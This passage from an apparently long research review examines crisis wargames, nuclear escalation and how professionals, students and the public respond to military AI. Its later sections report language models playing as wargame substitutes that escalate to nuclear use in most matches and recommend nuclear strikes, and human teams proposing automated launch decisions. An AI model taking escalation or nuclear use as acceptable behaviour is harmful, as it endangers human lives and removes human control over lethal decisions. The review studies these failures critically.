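SIGNAL's rules may encourage nuclear use. Scores are relative, so a player gains by making a rival worse off, and a high-yield weapon can destroy a rival's territory, resources and infrastructure in one turn. The score doesn't count deaths. Using a nuclear weapon costs about as much as other military actions, but only nuclear weapons remove territory permanently.

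Letchford and colleagues deliberately left out a built-in penalty for nuclear use because they reasoned that it would bias players against the behavior the game was supposed to measure. They left players to develop their own norms through threats, alliances and agreements. They also gave players conventional weapons that could do most of what the nuclear ones did, so nobody would feel forced to use a nuclear weapon.

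Leaving out a penalty is reasonable for comparing two sets of weapons, because the same rules apply in both conditions. But it makes 73% a poor estimate of how often the same people would use nuclear weapons in a real crisis. A real leader would expect enormous numbers of deaths and might lose allies or office. *Politically unthinkable*, a 2024 article on nuclear strategy, examines why nuclear use occurs in scenarios but not in practice, and argues that scenario designers should include the political difficulty of using nuclear weapons.

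Anonymity may also affect how people play. Letchford and colleagues think it has advantages, because players don't have to act as their employer or colleagues would expect. But it could also remove a useful source of restraint. A diplomat who destroys Purple during an exercise at her own ministry will have to explain her decision to colleagues, and an anonymous player won't. The designers saw some players provoke others with irrational behavior and some use nuclear weapons at random. They don't report how common this was, and they didn't test anonymity by assigning it to some players and not others, so its effect is unknown.

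The effect of the fixed number of rounds is easier to assess. Players knew that the game would end after round five, so anyone who struck late enough in that round would escape retaliation. When Reddie and Goldblum excluded the last round, the share of high-yield-only games with nuclear use fell from 73% to 61%. About one in six of the high-yield-only games that went nuclear therefore had nuclear use only in the last round.

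This shows that the last round mattered, but most nuclear use began while opponents could still respond. The calculation may understate the last round's effect, because a player who expects a strike in round five has a reason to strike in round four. Letchford and colleagues considered ending games at an unpredictable time, but they needed the board-game version to fit into scheduled events.

Two games from the 1950s also suggest that a game's design can affect whether players use nuclear weapons, even when the players are specialists. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes how two divisions of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that advised the Air Force, built competing simulations of the Cold War. The mathematicians' game was highly abstract, and its players used nuclear weapons several times. In one session, the United States and the Soviet Union began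 by attacking each other with hydrogen bombs, and a player representing the Middle East then occupied both countries.

The social scientists' game was a realistic role-play, and nobody in it ever used a nuclear weapon. In a later account, W. P. Davison recalled that players felt a crushing responsibility. People who had called for bold policies in their lectures and publications usually became cautious when they had to make the decisions themselves.

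*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to realism, which engaged the players' emotions. This is plausible, but RAND didn't assign people to the two games at random, and mathematicians and social scientists might have behaved differently in the same game. The comparison still shows that working on defense for a living doesn't guarantee restraint.

### The International Crisis Wargame

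In the International Crisis Wargame, teams of four to six people play the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country called Our State. Its neighbor, Other State, is equally powerful. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region, takes control of the region and threatens to defend it with nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades, mobilizes its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

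Each team chooses from sixteen actions and writes a plan explaining what it hopes to achieve. The two scenarios together take about three hours. Teams don't face a live opponent, and a team's first plan doesn't affect the second scenario.

Schneider and colleagues randomly varied whether teams had a cyber exploit, a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system and temporarily prevent a launch. They also varied whether Our State's own command system was vulnerable to the same kind of attack. The four conditions were an exploit only, a vulnerability only, both, and neither.

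In the second scenario, 21% of teams with only an exploit used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of those with both an exploit and a vulnerability. No team without an exploit did, although many scholars expected that a vulnerable country would be tempted to use its nuclear weapons before it lost control of them. If the four conditions were about the same size, the percentages represent roughly six and three teams. The difference between teams with and without an exploit is therefore fairly convincing, but the difference between 21% and 11% is not.

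Schneider and colleagues think overconfidence was the main danger. The briefing described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost identical terms, with the same uncertainty about how long the effect would last. Yet players tended to trust their own cyberattack and play down the enemy's. In the second scenario, 82% of teams with only an exploit used it. A little over 30% of teams that had no exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.

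Vulnerable teams were cautious about launching nuclear weapons, but some gave lower-level commanders the authority to launch or proposed automating the decision, which could make an accidental launch more likely. One team planned to protect its command system by disabling it and switching to "an autonomous level." Schneider and colleagues don't report what share of teams chose automation, but these plans show that people can be reluctant to start a nuclear war and still be willing to give up human control of the launch decision.

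The teams still escalated, even though few used nuclear weapons. In the second scenario, 85% launched air attacks and 81% put their nuclear forces on alert, up from 33% in the first.

The players were more experienced than a typical student sample. Of the 580, 56% described themselves as senior professionals with at least fifteen years of experience, and 18% as students or entry-level. Only 16% claimed nuclear expertise and 15% cyber expertise, so many of the senior players were non-experts by the definition used here. The sessions in Norway and Argentina drew mostly naval officers, those at Tufts University and MIT included graduate students, and the Stanford session brought together technologists, policy experts and diplomats.

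### Senior officials in archived games

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) uses declassified records of American wargames as evidence about people who advised presidents. According to *Article Review 120* (Ludvik, 2019), the records cover 26 games from 1958 to 1972, in which senior political and military leaders took part. Some players thought the games were realistic, including John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in games designed by the economist Thomas Schelling and remarked on their realism during the Cuban missile crisis.

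Pauly looked for the reasons players gave for not using nuclear weapons. Players cited fear of retaliation in twelve games, doubts about the weapons' military usefulness in nine, and concern for reputation in eight. They gave ethical reasons in only three games and worried about setting a precedent in one.

Ludvik takes the scarcity of ethical reasons as evidence against a nuclear taboo, a shared moral prohibition on using nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from their own game, where many players wrote that they wanted to avoid nuclear war. Neither kind of evidence settles the question, because a player can want to avoid nuclear war purely out of fear, and *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* argues that RAND's players made moral choices without discussing them in moral terms.

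Pauly's study also directly compares officials with undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s, and Ludvik reports that the officials were much more cautious. This comparison is better evidence that experience encourages nuclear restraint than anything in SIGNAL. Ludvik reasonably concludes that researchers shouldn't assume public opinion surveys represent the views of decision-makers.

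Even so, "similar" games may differ in ways that affect the result. The officials were also playing among colleagues, and perhaps superiors, whose opinion could affect their careers, so a reputation for recklessness would have harmed them much more than it would have harmed a Stanford sophomore.

Ludvik also has reservations about the archive. He considers roughly a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable and says most scenario descriptions are only a few words long. One game is described only as a "Poland crisis." If that crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO stayed out, the players' decision not to use nuclear weapons would be unsurprising and would reveal little about how cautious they were.

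### Why expertise cannot explain the gap on its own

SIGNAL and the International Crisis Wargame differ in almost every feature that could plausibly affect nuclear use.

| Feature | SIGNAL online | International Crisis Wargame |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One person | A team of four to six |
| Opponents | Two live players | None |
| Decisions | Up to five connected rounds | Two separate scenarios |
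| Aim | The highest relative score | Objectives that the team sets |
| Setting | Largely anonymous | Mostly face to face |
| Nuclear use counts when | Either armed player uses a weapon | The team includes it in its plan |

The number of opportunities alone could account for much of the gap. A five-round SIGNAL game gives two armed players ten chances in all to use a nuclear weapon. If each chance were independent and had the same 12% probability of nuclear use, about 73% of games would include it. That 12% rate is close to the 9% of teams that used nuclear weapons in their single turn in the second scenario of the International Crisis Wargame. The assumption of independence is crude, since players react to one another, but the calculation shows that comparing the two headline figures directly is misleading.

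Teams may also stop members who would have used nuclear weapons if they were deciding alone. One participant in the International Crisis Wargame reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal." In SIGNAL, the same person could have played the nuclear card without anyone's approval. Even a group that shares its members' hawkish biases can block the most aggressive member.

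The scenarios also encouraged different ways of thinking. SIGNAL's players were trying to win a competition on an abstract map. The cabinets read about an invasion of their country, and many wrote that they wanted to restore the situation before it. The players' backgrounds may therefore not explain the difference, since Mechanical Turk workers might have responded to the invasion in the same way, and admirals playing SIGNAL might have bombed Purple for the points.

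Students and senior professionals played identical scenarios in the International Crisis Wargame, as a test of expertise requires, and Schneider and colleagues suggest dividing the sample by expertise in future work. Nuclear use would be hard to study this way because only about ten teams chose it. Nuclear alerts would be more promising, since a third of teams ordered one in the first scenario. Even then, players weren't assigned to teams by expertise, and a team with one student and four officers would be hard to classify.

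## How security professionals respond to AI in simulated crises

Defense specialists' responses to AI provide a baseline for judging whether students or diplomats respond differently. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) studied specialists' responses with a crisis game designed at Stanford. They recruited 214 national security experts from the military, intelligence agencies, government and academia, who played in 48 teams. Some of the academics may never have had a defense career, so the group may not be purely expert by the definition used here.

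### An AI weapon in the Taiwan Strait

In the game, it is 2026 and an American aircraft carrier and its escorts are near the Taiwan Strait. Boats from China's maritime militia are maneuvering dangerously around them and have fired on an American helicopter, without hurting anyone. Each team plays the deputies of the president's main security advisers. The commander of the carrier group wants permission to use a new AI system that links the ships' defenses and identifies threats. The system can fire by itself or leave that decision to a person. According to the briefing, letting it fire by itself makes the defenses 25–30% more effective.

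The teams could recommend any number of orders to the president from a list of seven. They could advise the ships to hold fire at all costs or to fire on nearby Chinese boats. They could also let the AI choose targets and fire, let it choose targets for a person to fire at, or leave both decisions to people. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

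Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied two parts of the weapon's description. Some teams read that it had assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time in testing, and others read 95–99%. Some read that the crew had only basic training on the system, and others that the crew was well trained and the system had passed tests in conditions much like the crisis.

In the second move, the president uses the weapon whatever the team recommended. Three days later, a destroyer connected to the AI system opens fire on militia boats and kills Chinese fishermen. The teams learn that the system malfunctioned and must plan a response to one of two versions of China, again assigned at random. In one, Xi Jinping says in a secret speech that the time has come to take Taiwan, and China claims control of the surrounding sea and air. In the other, China denounces the United States but calls for calm and withdraws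 its boats from around the carrier group.

China's posture changed what the teams chose. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect on their orders.

The accuracy result is alarming at face value. The less accurate system misjudges 15 to 30 of every 100 threats, and the more accurate one misjudges 1 to 5. A team with calibrated trust should be much more willing to let the more accurate system fire on its own, especially with fishermen nearby.

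But the game had too few teams to rule out a large effect. An even split would put 24 teams on each side of a comparison. If about half of all teams chose an order, the true difference between the sides would have to be roughly 40 percentage points, such as 30% against 70%, for the game to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A navy would want to know if better accuracy raised support for automatic fire from 40% to 60%, but a game this size would miss that change about seven times in ten.

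The treatments also differed in strength. The accuracy figure was one line in a long briefing, and some teams may have paid it little attention. Nobody could overlook China's posture, which determined whether the boats left and whether Beijing claimed Taiwan's airspace. The game is therefore good evidence that professionals respond to an adversary's actions, but weak evidence that they ignore their own AI's reliability.

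The teams were fairly consistent from one move to the next. The probability of aggressive choices in the second move was 94% after aggressive choices in the first and 65% after de-escalatory ones. These percentages make the teams seem more warlike than they were, because Lamparth and colleagues classified 12 of the 14 options in the second move as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare one kind of player with another.

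### Not knowing what AI a rival has

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises from 2023 in which the AI belonged to the rival, not to the players' side as in the Stanford game. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They ran a nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a maritime dispute with the rival, another nuclear power. The rival followed a script that escalated in every round, whatever the players did.

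CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. One received an estimate of how far the rival had built AI into its military and its decision-making. The other knew that the rival had AI systems but not how extensive they were. The rest of the briefing was identical.

In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options, graded from 1 to 6 by how escalatory they were. In the second, the rival fired cruise missiles at the ally, reportedly killing as many as 20 allied troops and four of the players' own military advisers. In the third, heavy conventional strikes hit both countries, including early-warning radars.

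In response to the third-round strikes, players who knew the rival's AI capabilities preferred limited strikes, and some hoped to leave a way out that both the rival's leaders and its algorithms would recognize. Players who didn't know the capabilities chose a harsher conventional response and argued for "escalating to de-escalate." The two groups did not differ significantly in their first-round strategies, in which parts of the rival's military network they wanted to attack, or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

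This reaction is plausible, because someone who can't predict how an enemy will make decisions may prefer to destroy the enemy's weapons. There was also a hint of it in the first round, when level-3 options made up 60% of the choices in the group that didn't know and 36% in the group that did, although the average level was about the same.

Still, the finding is fragile. CSIS reports at least six comparisons, and the chance of at least one false positive in six independent tests is about one in four. Players also discussed the crisis with their group before choosing, so one persuasive colleague could have changed several answers.

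The experiment's design does not support CSIS's claim that the results run contrary to the view that AI is inherently escalatory. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the comparison shows only the effect of knowing about the AI. Measuring the effect of the AI itself would require another group facing a rival without any, which CSIS proposes for future research. It also proposes running the experiment with members of the public, because experts "tend to get things wrong and may not see change."

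### Less willing to act, less willing to forgive

*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments with American national security experts. In one, the experts were less likely to take military action when an AI had analyzed the intelligence than when people had. If they ran Norland's cabinet, they would be less likely to launch a cyberattack based on an 80% estimate from an AI than on the same estimate from a human analyst.

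The other experiment concerned an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more warranted when the weapon used AI than when only humans operated it. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg conclude that practitioners are less forgiving of mistakes by AI systems than of similar mistakes by people.

Distrust of AI can therefore restrain a crisis or inflame it, since experts who doubt their own side's AI hold back, while those who blame a rival's AI want to retaliate. In the second move of the Stanford game, an American system kills Chinese fishermen. An American government might expect to calm Beijing by explaining that the software malfunctioned, but the explanation could make matters worse if Chinese officials reacted as these American experts did. We shouldn't assume that they would, but the question is worth putting to Chinese players.

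Reluctance to act on a machine's analysis isn't necessarily algorithm aversion, because the machine may be wrong. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses the case to show what a country could lose if it trusted such a system completely. He also points out that developers would have to train an AI early-warning system on simulated data, since there is no large record of real nuclear attacks. An officer would therefore have little basis for deciding how much to trust it.

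Horowitz argues that trust in a technology tends to go through phases. Early on, users overrate the technology and stop looking for errors. Later, it may improve faster than its reputation, and people then use it too little, which he calls a "trust gap." His own experiment with Lin-Greenberg doesn't fit this sequence neatly, because the experts were already wary in 2022, when military AI was at an early stage. But if he is right that experience changes trust, their wariness isn't permanent, and researchers shouldn't use the 2022 result as a fixed benchmark for non-experts tested years later.

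Security professionals may also use AI they don't trust. Lushenko (2023) warns of this possibility among American officers in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, and calls it a serious problem. An officer might approve a distrusted system because a superior wants it or the alternatives look worse. An exercise that asks players only how much they trust the AI could therefore be a poor guide to whether they would use it.

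### When AI runs the attack or makes the decision

Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University has tested how professionals react when AI plays a larger role in a crisis. According to the university's Wilder School, where he teaches, one simulation involved almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals in the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia. In the scenario, a foreign government was interfering in an election in the player's country. Depending on the version, the attackers were human hackers, human hackers with some help from AI, or an AI program directing the whole operation.

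Players who faced the AI-run attack hesitated more than the others. They doubted their training and were more likely to ask for additional intelligence. Those who faced human hackers, with or without AI assistance, generally followed their training.

A small group believed that AI could eventually replace their profession entirely. Unlike the other players, they took risks and made decisions that contradicted their training when they faced the AI-run attack. Whyte calls this way of thinking the "Great Machine" problem, a misplaced faith that one invention will displace everything else. His historical example is the radio wave, which inspired attempts to build death rays before it led to radar.

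The players' recklessness is worrying, but their belief that AI will replace them may not have caused it. Whyte randomized which attacker players faced, but not what they believed about AI. People who expect a machine to replace them may already be more fatalistic, less attached to their jobs or more inclined to gamble. To test this, an experiment could give players an article before the crisis begins, either about AI replacing their profession or about AI assisting it.

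The evidence on training is mixed. The VCU Wilder School reports that experience and education influenced how professionals responded to AI-assisted attacks but not to the AI-run attack. The abstract of *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (Whyte, 2025) reports that respondents' level of training "mediated" the restraining effects of AI. This presumably means that the effects differed with training, since a short simulation can't change how much training a person has had. Among players who thought AI could fully replace them, education did much less to encourage prudent decisions.

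The two accounts may describe different data, because the abstract mentions decision-makers from across the United States but not from the three European countries. In both, professional preparation had less influence in some of the situations where it would be most useful. If experience makes no difference when an AI runs the attack, students and professionals might react similarly. Whyte's results can't establish that, because even his least experienced participants worked in the field.

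Whyte's *Bolts from the blue* examines AI on the player's own side. According to the VCU Wilder School, he ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals, comparing crises with no AI, with AI that gave advice, and with AI that had the authority to make decisions. When the AI was in charge across several areas, players hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence. When it only advised them, they behaved much as they would in a traditional crisis.

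Whyte doubts that getting used to the technology will be enough to prevent this hesitation. He attributes it to uncertainty about what the system can do, who is in command, and who is morally responsible for the result. Practice with the software might show officials how well it works, but it would not settle who is accountable if the system's mistakes kill people.

### Caution is not always restraint

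Taken together, the experiments suggest that the AI's position in the crisis matters more than its mere presence.

| What the AI does | Comparison | Professionals' response |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzes their own side's intelligence | AI or human analysts (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg) | Less willing to take military action |
| Advises them | AI advice or no AI (VCU Wilder School) | Little change |
| Makes decisions for their own side | AI authority or no AI (VCU Wilder School) | More hesitation and requests for intelligence |
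| Controls their own ships' weapons | Higher or lower accuracy (Lamparth and colleagues) | No detectable change |
| Runs an attack on them | AI or human attackers (VCU Wilder School) | More hesitation, except among a reckless minority |
| Supports a rival's military | Unknown or known capabilities (CSIS) | Harsher conventional response in the last round |
| Operates a rival's weapon that kills their troops | AI or human operators (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg) | More support for retaliation |

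The top two rows look inconsistent, since analysis is a form of advice. They may differ because Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg asked about military action, while Whyte looked at broader crisis behavior. A player could follow the usual procedures, request the usual amount of intelligence and still be a little less willing to fire.

The value of hesitation also depends on the crisis. If Norland's cabinet asks for more intelligence about the blackout, somebody may inspect the burned-out transformer and prevent a war. But if missiles are on their way to the port, the same request wastes the time available to move the ships. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) used a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan to consider how an AI adviser might affect the US National Security Council. It suggested that the adviser could slow decisions down, and could either reduce groupthink or make it worse.

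West Point cadets and civilians both performed the aircraft-identification task, but none of these studies also gave its crisis to students or the public. The studies therefore provide a benchmark for professionals but don't directly measure how non-experts differ from them. A researcher could collect much of the missing evidence cheaply by giving Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's two scenarios to diplomats, students and members of the public.

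### Language models as substitute players

Diplomats are harder to recruit than students, so researchers may want to use a language model to play them instead. Lamparth and colleagues tested this idea with the Stanford game. They gave the game's briefing to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, along with descriptions of six players' ages, genders and professional backgrounds. In each game, one model wrote the whole team's discussion and then the team's decisions. The researchers ran 80 games for each version of the setup.

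GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern as the human teams: China's posture affected their responses, while accuracy and crew training had no effect. GPT-3.5 also responded to crew training. But two of the three matches are null results, which a model can reproduce by ignoring the information.

The models matched people less closely on individual decisions. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 at rates that didn't differ statistically significantly from people's, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With 48 human teams, a fairly large difference could go undetected. Newer models were not more humanlike by this measure, although GPT-3.5 was more willing than the other two to fire at Chinese boats.

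The simulated discussions were much less convincing than the choices. The players gave short speeches, almost always agreed, and rarely responded to each other's arguments, even when the instructions emphasized that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues call the result "farcical harmony." This is a serious defect in a substitute for a cabinet, where a diplomat may be included to disagree with the defense minister.

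Lamparth and colleagues found that the descriptions of the players barely affected the models' responses, which is the most important result for anyone who wants to simulate a missing type of player. Changing the players' mix of backgrounds made no significant difference. Even describing everyone on a team as a "strict pacifist" or everyone as an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to any of the models in either move.

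With 80 games in each group, a comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 22 percentage points, so it could miss smaller effects. But a group of sociopaths should differ from a group of pacifists by more than that. If a model can't reproduce that difference, there is no reason to trust how it simulates the subtler one between a Norwegian ambassador and an American colonel.

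These three models are now old, and none of the 2026 studies described here repeats the pacifist and sociopath test. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) make the nearest comparison with human players. They gave six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, the same materials that American MBA classes used in four crisis simulations, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire.

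In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, which is hardly better than guessing. Each decision had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time.

Part of the drop may come from how the researchers ran the test. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before they made their second set of choices. The prompt asked the models to give their choices for both rounds in one answer. It also told them to act as an experienced geopolitical analyst, although they were being compared with students.

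There's also no measure of how often two groups of students would agree, so the model's 54% match is hard to interpret. If two classes playing Taiwan made the same choices only half the time, a model that matched 54% of their choices would be an excellent substitute for a class.

Some newer models do respond differently depending on which country they represent. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 nuclear policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country making the decision. Eight models answered every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use at rates from 8% to 23%, and seven of the eight did so most often when the country was North Korea.

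This is more sensitivity than the Stanford models showed to pacifists and sociopaths, but it isn't evidence of accurate role-play. North Korea might really be more willing to make nuclear threats in these situations, or the models might be repeating a stereotype from their training data. Jensen and colleagues say they can't judge from their design whether such differences are strategically appropriate.

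The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, even though only the order of the options changed between runs. Real diplomats also disagree, but they do so because they have had different careers, serve different governments and remember different crises. None of these causes the variation between five runs of one model, so that variation can't show how experience affects a decision.

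The language of the prompt can also affect what a model recommends. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a fictional contest over a strategic resource in which only one side had nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of the models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A researcher simulating a Japanese diplomat might therefore get different decisions in English than in Japanese.

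Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, objects that a model will never hold a grudge against the facilitator or forget things the way people do, and that such human oddities help a game resemble a real conflict. She doubts that better models will ever solve this. That seems too strong, because a future model might reproduce human forgetting, and researchers could test whether it does. But her objection implies the right standard, which is that a substitute player has to make the mistakes the missing person would make, so a model that simply gives better advice would fail.

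In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) lists "role collapse" among five ways that games with language models can fail. He argues that no such game should influence policy without a safety case that others can audit. For now, he would use open-ended wargames only to stress-test AI systems that influence decisions.

### The dispute over why models escalate

A model that escalates more than people do would be a poor stand-in for them, but researchers might be able to correct for the difference if they knew its cause. In 2026 they disagreed about the cause. The disagreement began with *AI Arms and Influence*, in which Payne (2026) had advanced models play opposing leaders in nuclear crises. According to the summary in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), three models played 21 matches, with tactical nuclear use in 95% of them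 and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%.

More advanced models have not reliably escalated less. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which all five models tested showed escalation, and a 2025 study that found similar risks in 12 newer models.

Panda and Reddie think the likely cause is the models' training data. The classic texts of nuclear strategy are about threats, resolve and deterrence, and much less has been available on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, to make their threats believable, and discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would learn the threats without the doubts. Panda and Reddie therefore argue that games between models provide evidence about the models but little about how people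 would behave.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the escalation comes from the game instead. They are analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They set two AI-run nuclear states against each other in a border dispute. The AI players avoided war when they set their own aims, and again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

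The researchers ran each version only a few times. Their setup also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, because it let the players write their own moves and set their own goals. The researchers say they don't know which difference mattered.

Some older evidence from the Stanford study, which ran many more games, supports their suspicion. Lamparth and colleagues ran the first move with and without the president's three priorities. Including them made GPT-3.5 about 17 percentage points more likely to fire at Chinese boats. It also made GPT-4 about 24 points less likely to order the ships to hold fire unless attacked, and GPT-4o about 10 points less likely. One of the priorities was to avoid escalating the crisis. An explicit list of goals can evidently make a model more aggressive even when restraint is on the list, perhaps because protecting American lives came first.

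Training could still have an influence. The three models received the same priorities but changed by different amounts, so the goal and the model both seem to matter. Payne's results suggest the same. Claude Sonnet 4 was patient when a game had no fixed end but took nuclear gambles when it faced a deadline, much as SIGNAL's human players had a reason to strike in the last round. In the podcast episode *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (2026), Schneider, who co-wrote the Stanford study, discusses why models tend to escalate once the stakes become open-ended. Both observations could be right, because open-ended stakes are different from an open-ended schedule.

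*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a defense research institute in London, gives a less alarming account. It found that when models played the games, nuclear use was usually limited and aimed at military operations, and all-out war was not the usual result. Its author had reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises. That agreement is encouraging for using models as players, but the same person's assumptions could have shaped both the exercises and the simulations.

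League and Dawson warn that repetition alone doesn't make a wargame's results accurate, because repeating a biased game gives a precise but wrong answer. They found that in their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever was happening in the game, so a hundred runs would have made that result look very reliable.

They propose an experiment that keeps the model and scenario fixed but varies whether the players choose moves from a menu or write their own, and whether they receive a goal or set their own. They estimate that this would take only a few hundred runs. Giving the same four versions to teams of officers and teams of diplomats would be slower and far more expensive, but it would show whether an explicit goal makes people escalate too, and whether it affects one profession more than the other.

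## Trust in automated recommendations among the public, students and cadets

Crisis games with security professionals can show that an AI changes people's choices, but they rarely show whether people trust it too much. To measure excess trust, researchers have asked thousands of people without defense careers to identify aircraft, a task with a right answer, and have given students and cadets similar tasks.

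### The aircraft-identification task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked people to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's. Participants learned to look at the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practiced on five aircraft with no time limit and immediately found out whether each answer was right.

Participants then completed ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft that had some features partly covered. In the five harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden, so even a careful participant might not be able to work out the answer.

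After the participant answered, a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, usually offered its own identification. The instructions described the team member either as having had "extensive testing and training" for these conditions or as still being tested and trained. The participant then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it. In about one round in nine, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood.

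The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the AI and the analyst were wrong about half the time, however thorough their supposed testing. Participants who had misidentified the aircraft were right to switch when the advice was correct, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake.

### How knowledge of AI affects reliance

Horowitz and Kahn gave the task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were nationally representative except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults. Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice.

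The researchers also scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1, based on a quiz about AI, exposure to the subject, and experience with programming and AI products. They expected people with a little knowledge to rely on AI the most, a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners gain confidence before they know enough to see what they are missing.

The results fit this prediction. In the statistical model, the probability of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Each part of the score produced a similar curve. For familiarity with AI, the probability rose from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%.

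The evidence for the rise among beginners is stronger than the evidence for the fall among experts. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The published coefficients put the peak at a score of about 0.42, so the estimated decline is based on a small minority of participants. The predicted figure falls to 16% only at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the paper's data summary, it is about 19%, almost the same as for people who knew nothing about AI.

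The raw averages also rose and then fell, but they peaked much earlier, at a score of about 0.22. The data therefore support the pattern of reliance rising and then falling as AI background increases, but it is unclear how much background a person needs before reliance starts to fall.

Horowitz and Kahn also examined how often people who had done badly in practice corrected a mistake, rather than introduced one, when they changed their answer after AI advice. The share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from around 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people decide when to switch, even if it has little effect on how often they do.

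People who got every practice answer wrong switched their answers in over 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every one right. The most accurate people switched more often for the well-tested AI (about 20% of the time) than for the less-tested one (16%), while the least accurate switched at about the same rate for both.

People's general attitude to AI had a similar influence. Describing a system as well tested made people with above-average trust in AI substantially more likely to follow it, but had little effect on those with below-average trust. A briefing on a system's reliability may therefore have the least effect on the people who most distrust AI.

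### West Point cadets and young civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a required international relations course, and 236 completed the task for a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 people from the original nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Result | Cadets | Young public |
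|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all AI-advice rounds analyzed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds when the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer after advice from a well-tested source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer after advice from a less-tested source | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| "Algorithm aversion," as a share of all AI-advice rounds analyzed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

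The top two rows give the same mistake as a percentage of different totals. Suppose the AI advises members of the public in 100 rounds and is wrong in 50, and they switch to the wrong answer in nine. That is 9% of all the rounds, but 18% of the rounds in which they could have made the mistake. The higher figure is more useful to someone designing an oversight job, who needs to know how often a person will miss the system's errors.

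The estimates of 8.3% for cadets (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%) are also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The intervals do not overlap, so the cadets' advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, although it is based on only 20 rounds in which a cadet followed wrong advice.

The cadets' advantage over the public may be larger than it appears. When a participant's first answer is already wrong and the AI gives the same answer, its advice can't cause a switch. This would have happened more often with the public, who were less accurate. If first answers were as accurate as practice answers, members of the public who started with the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one about 35% of the time, compared with 11% for cadets. These estimates are rough because participants had no time limit during practice.

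The cadets also distinguished between well-tested and less-tested advisers, while the public barely did. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to either group. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' responses as a sign of calibrated trust, since they depended on evidence about the adviser rather than its type.

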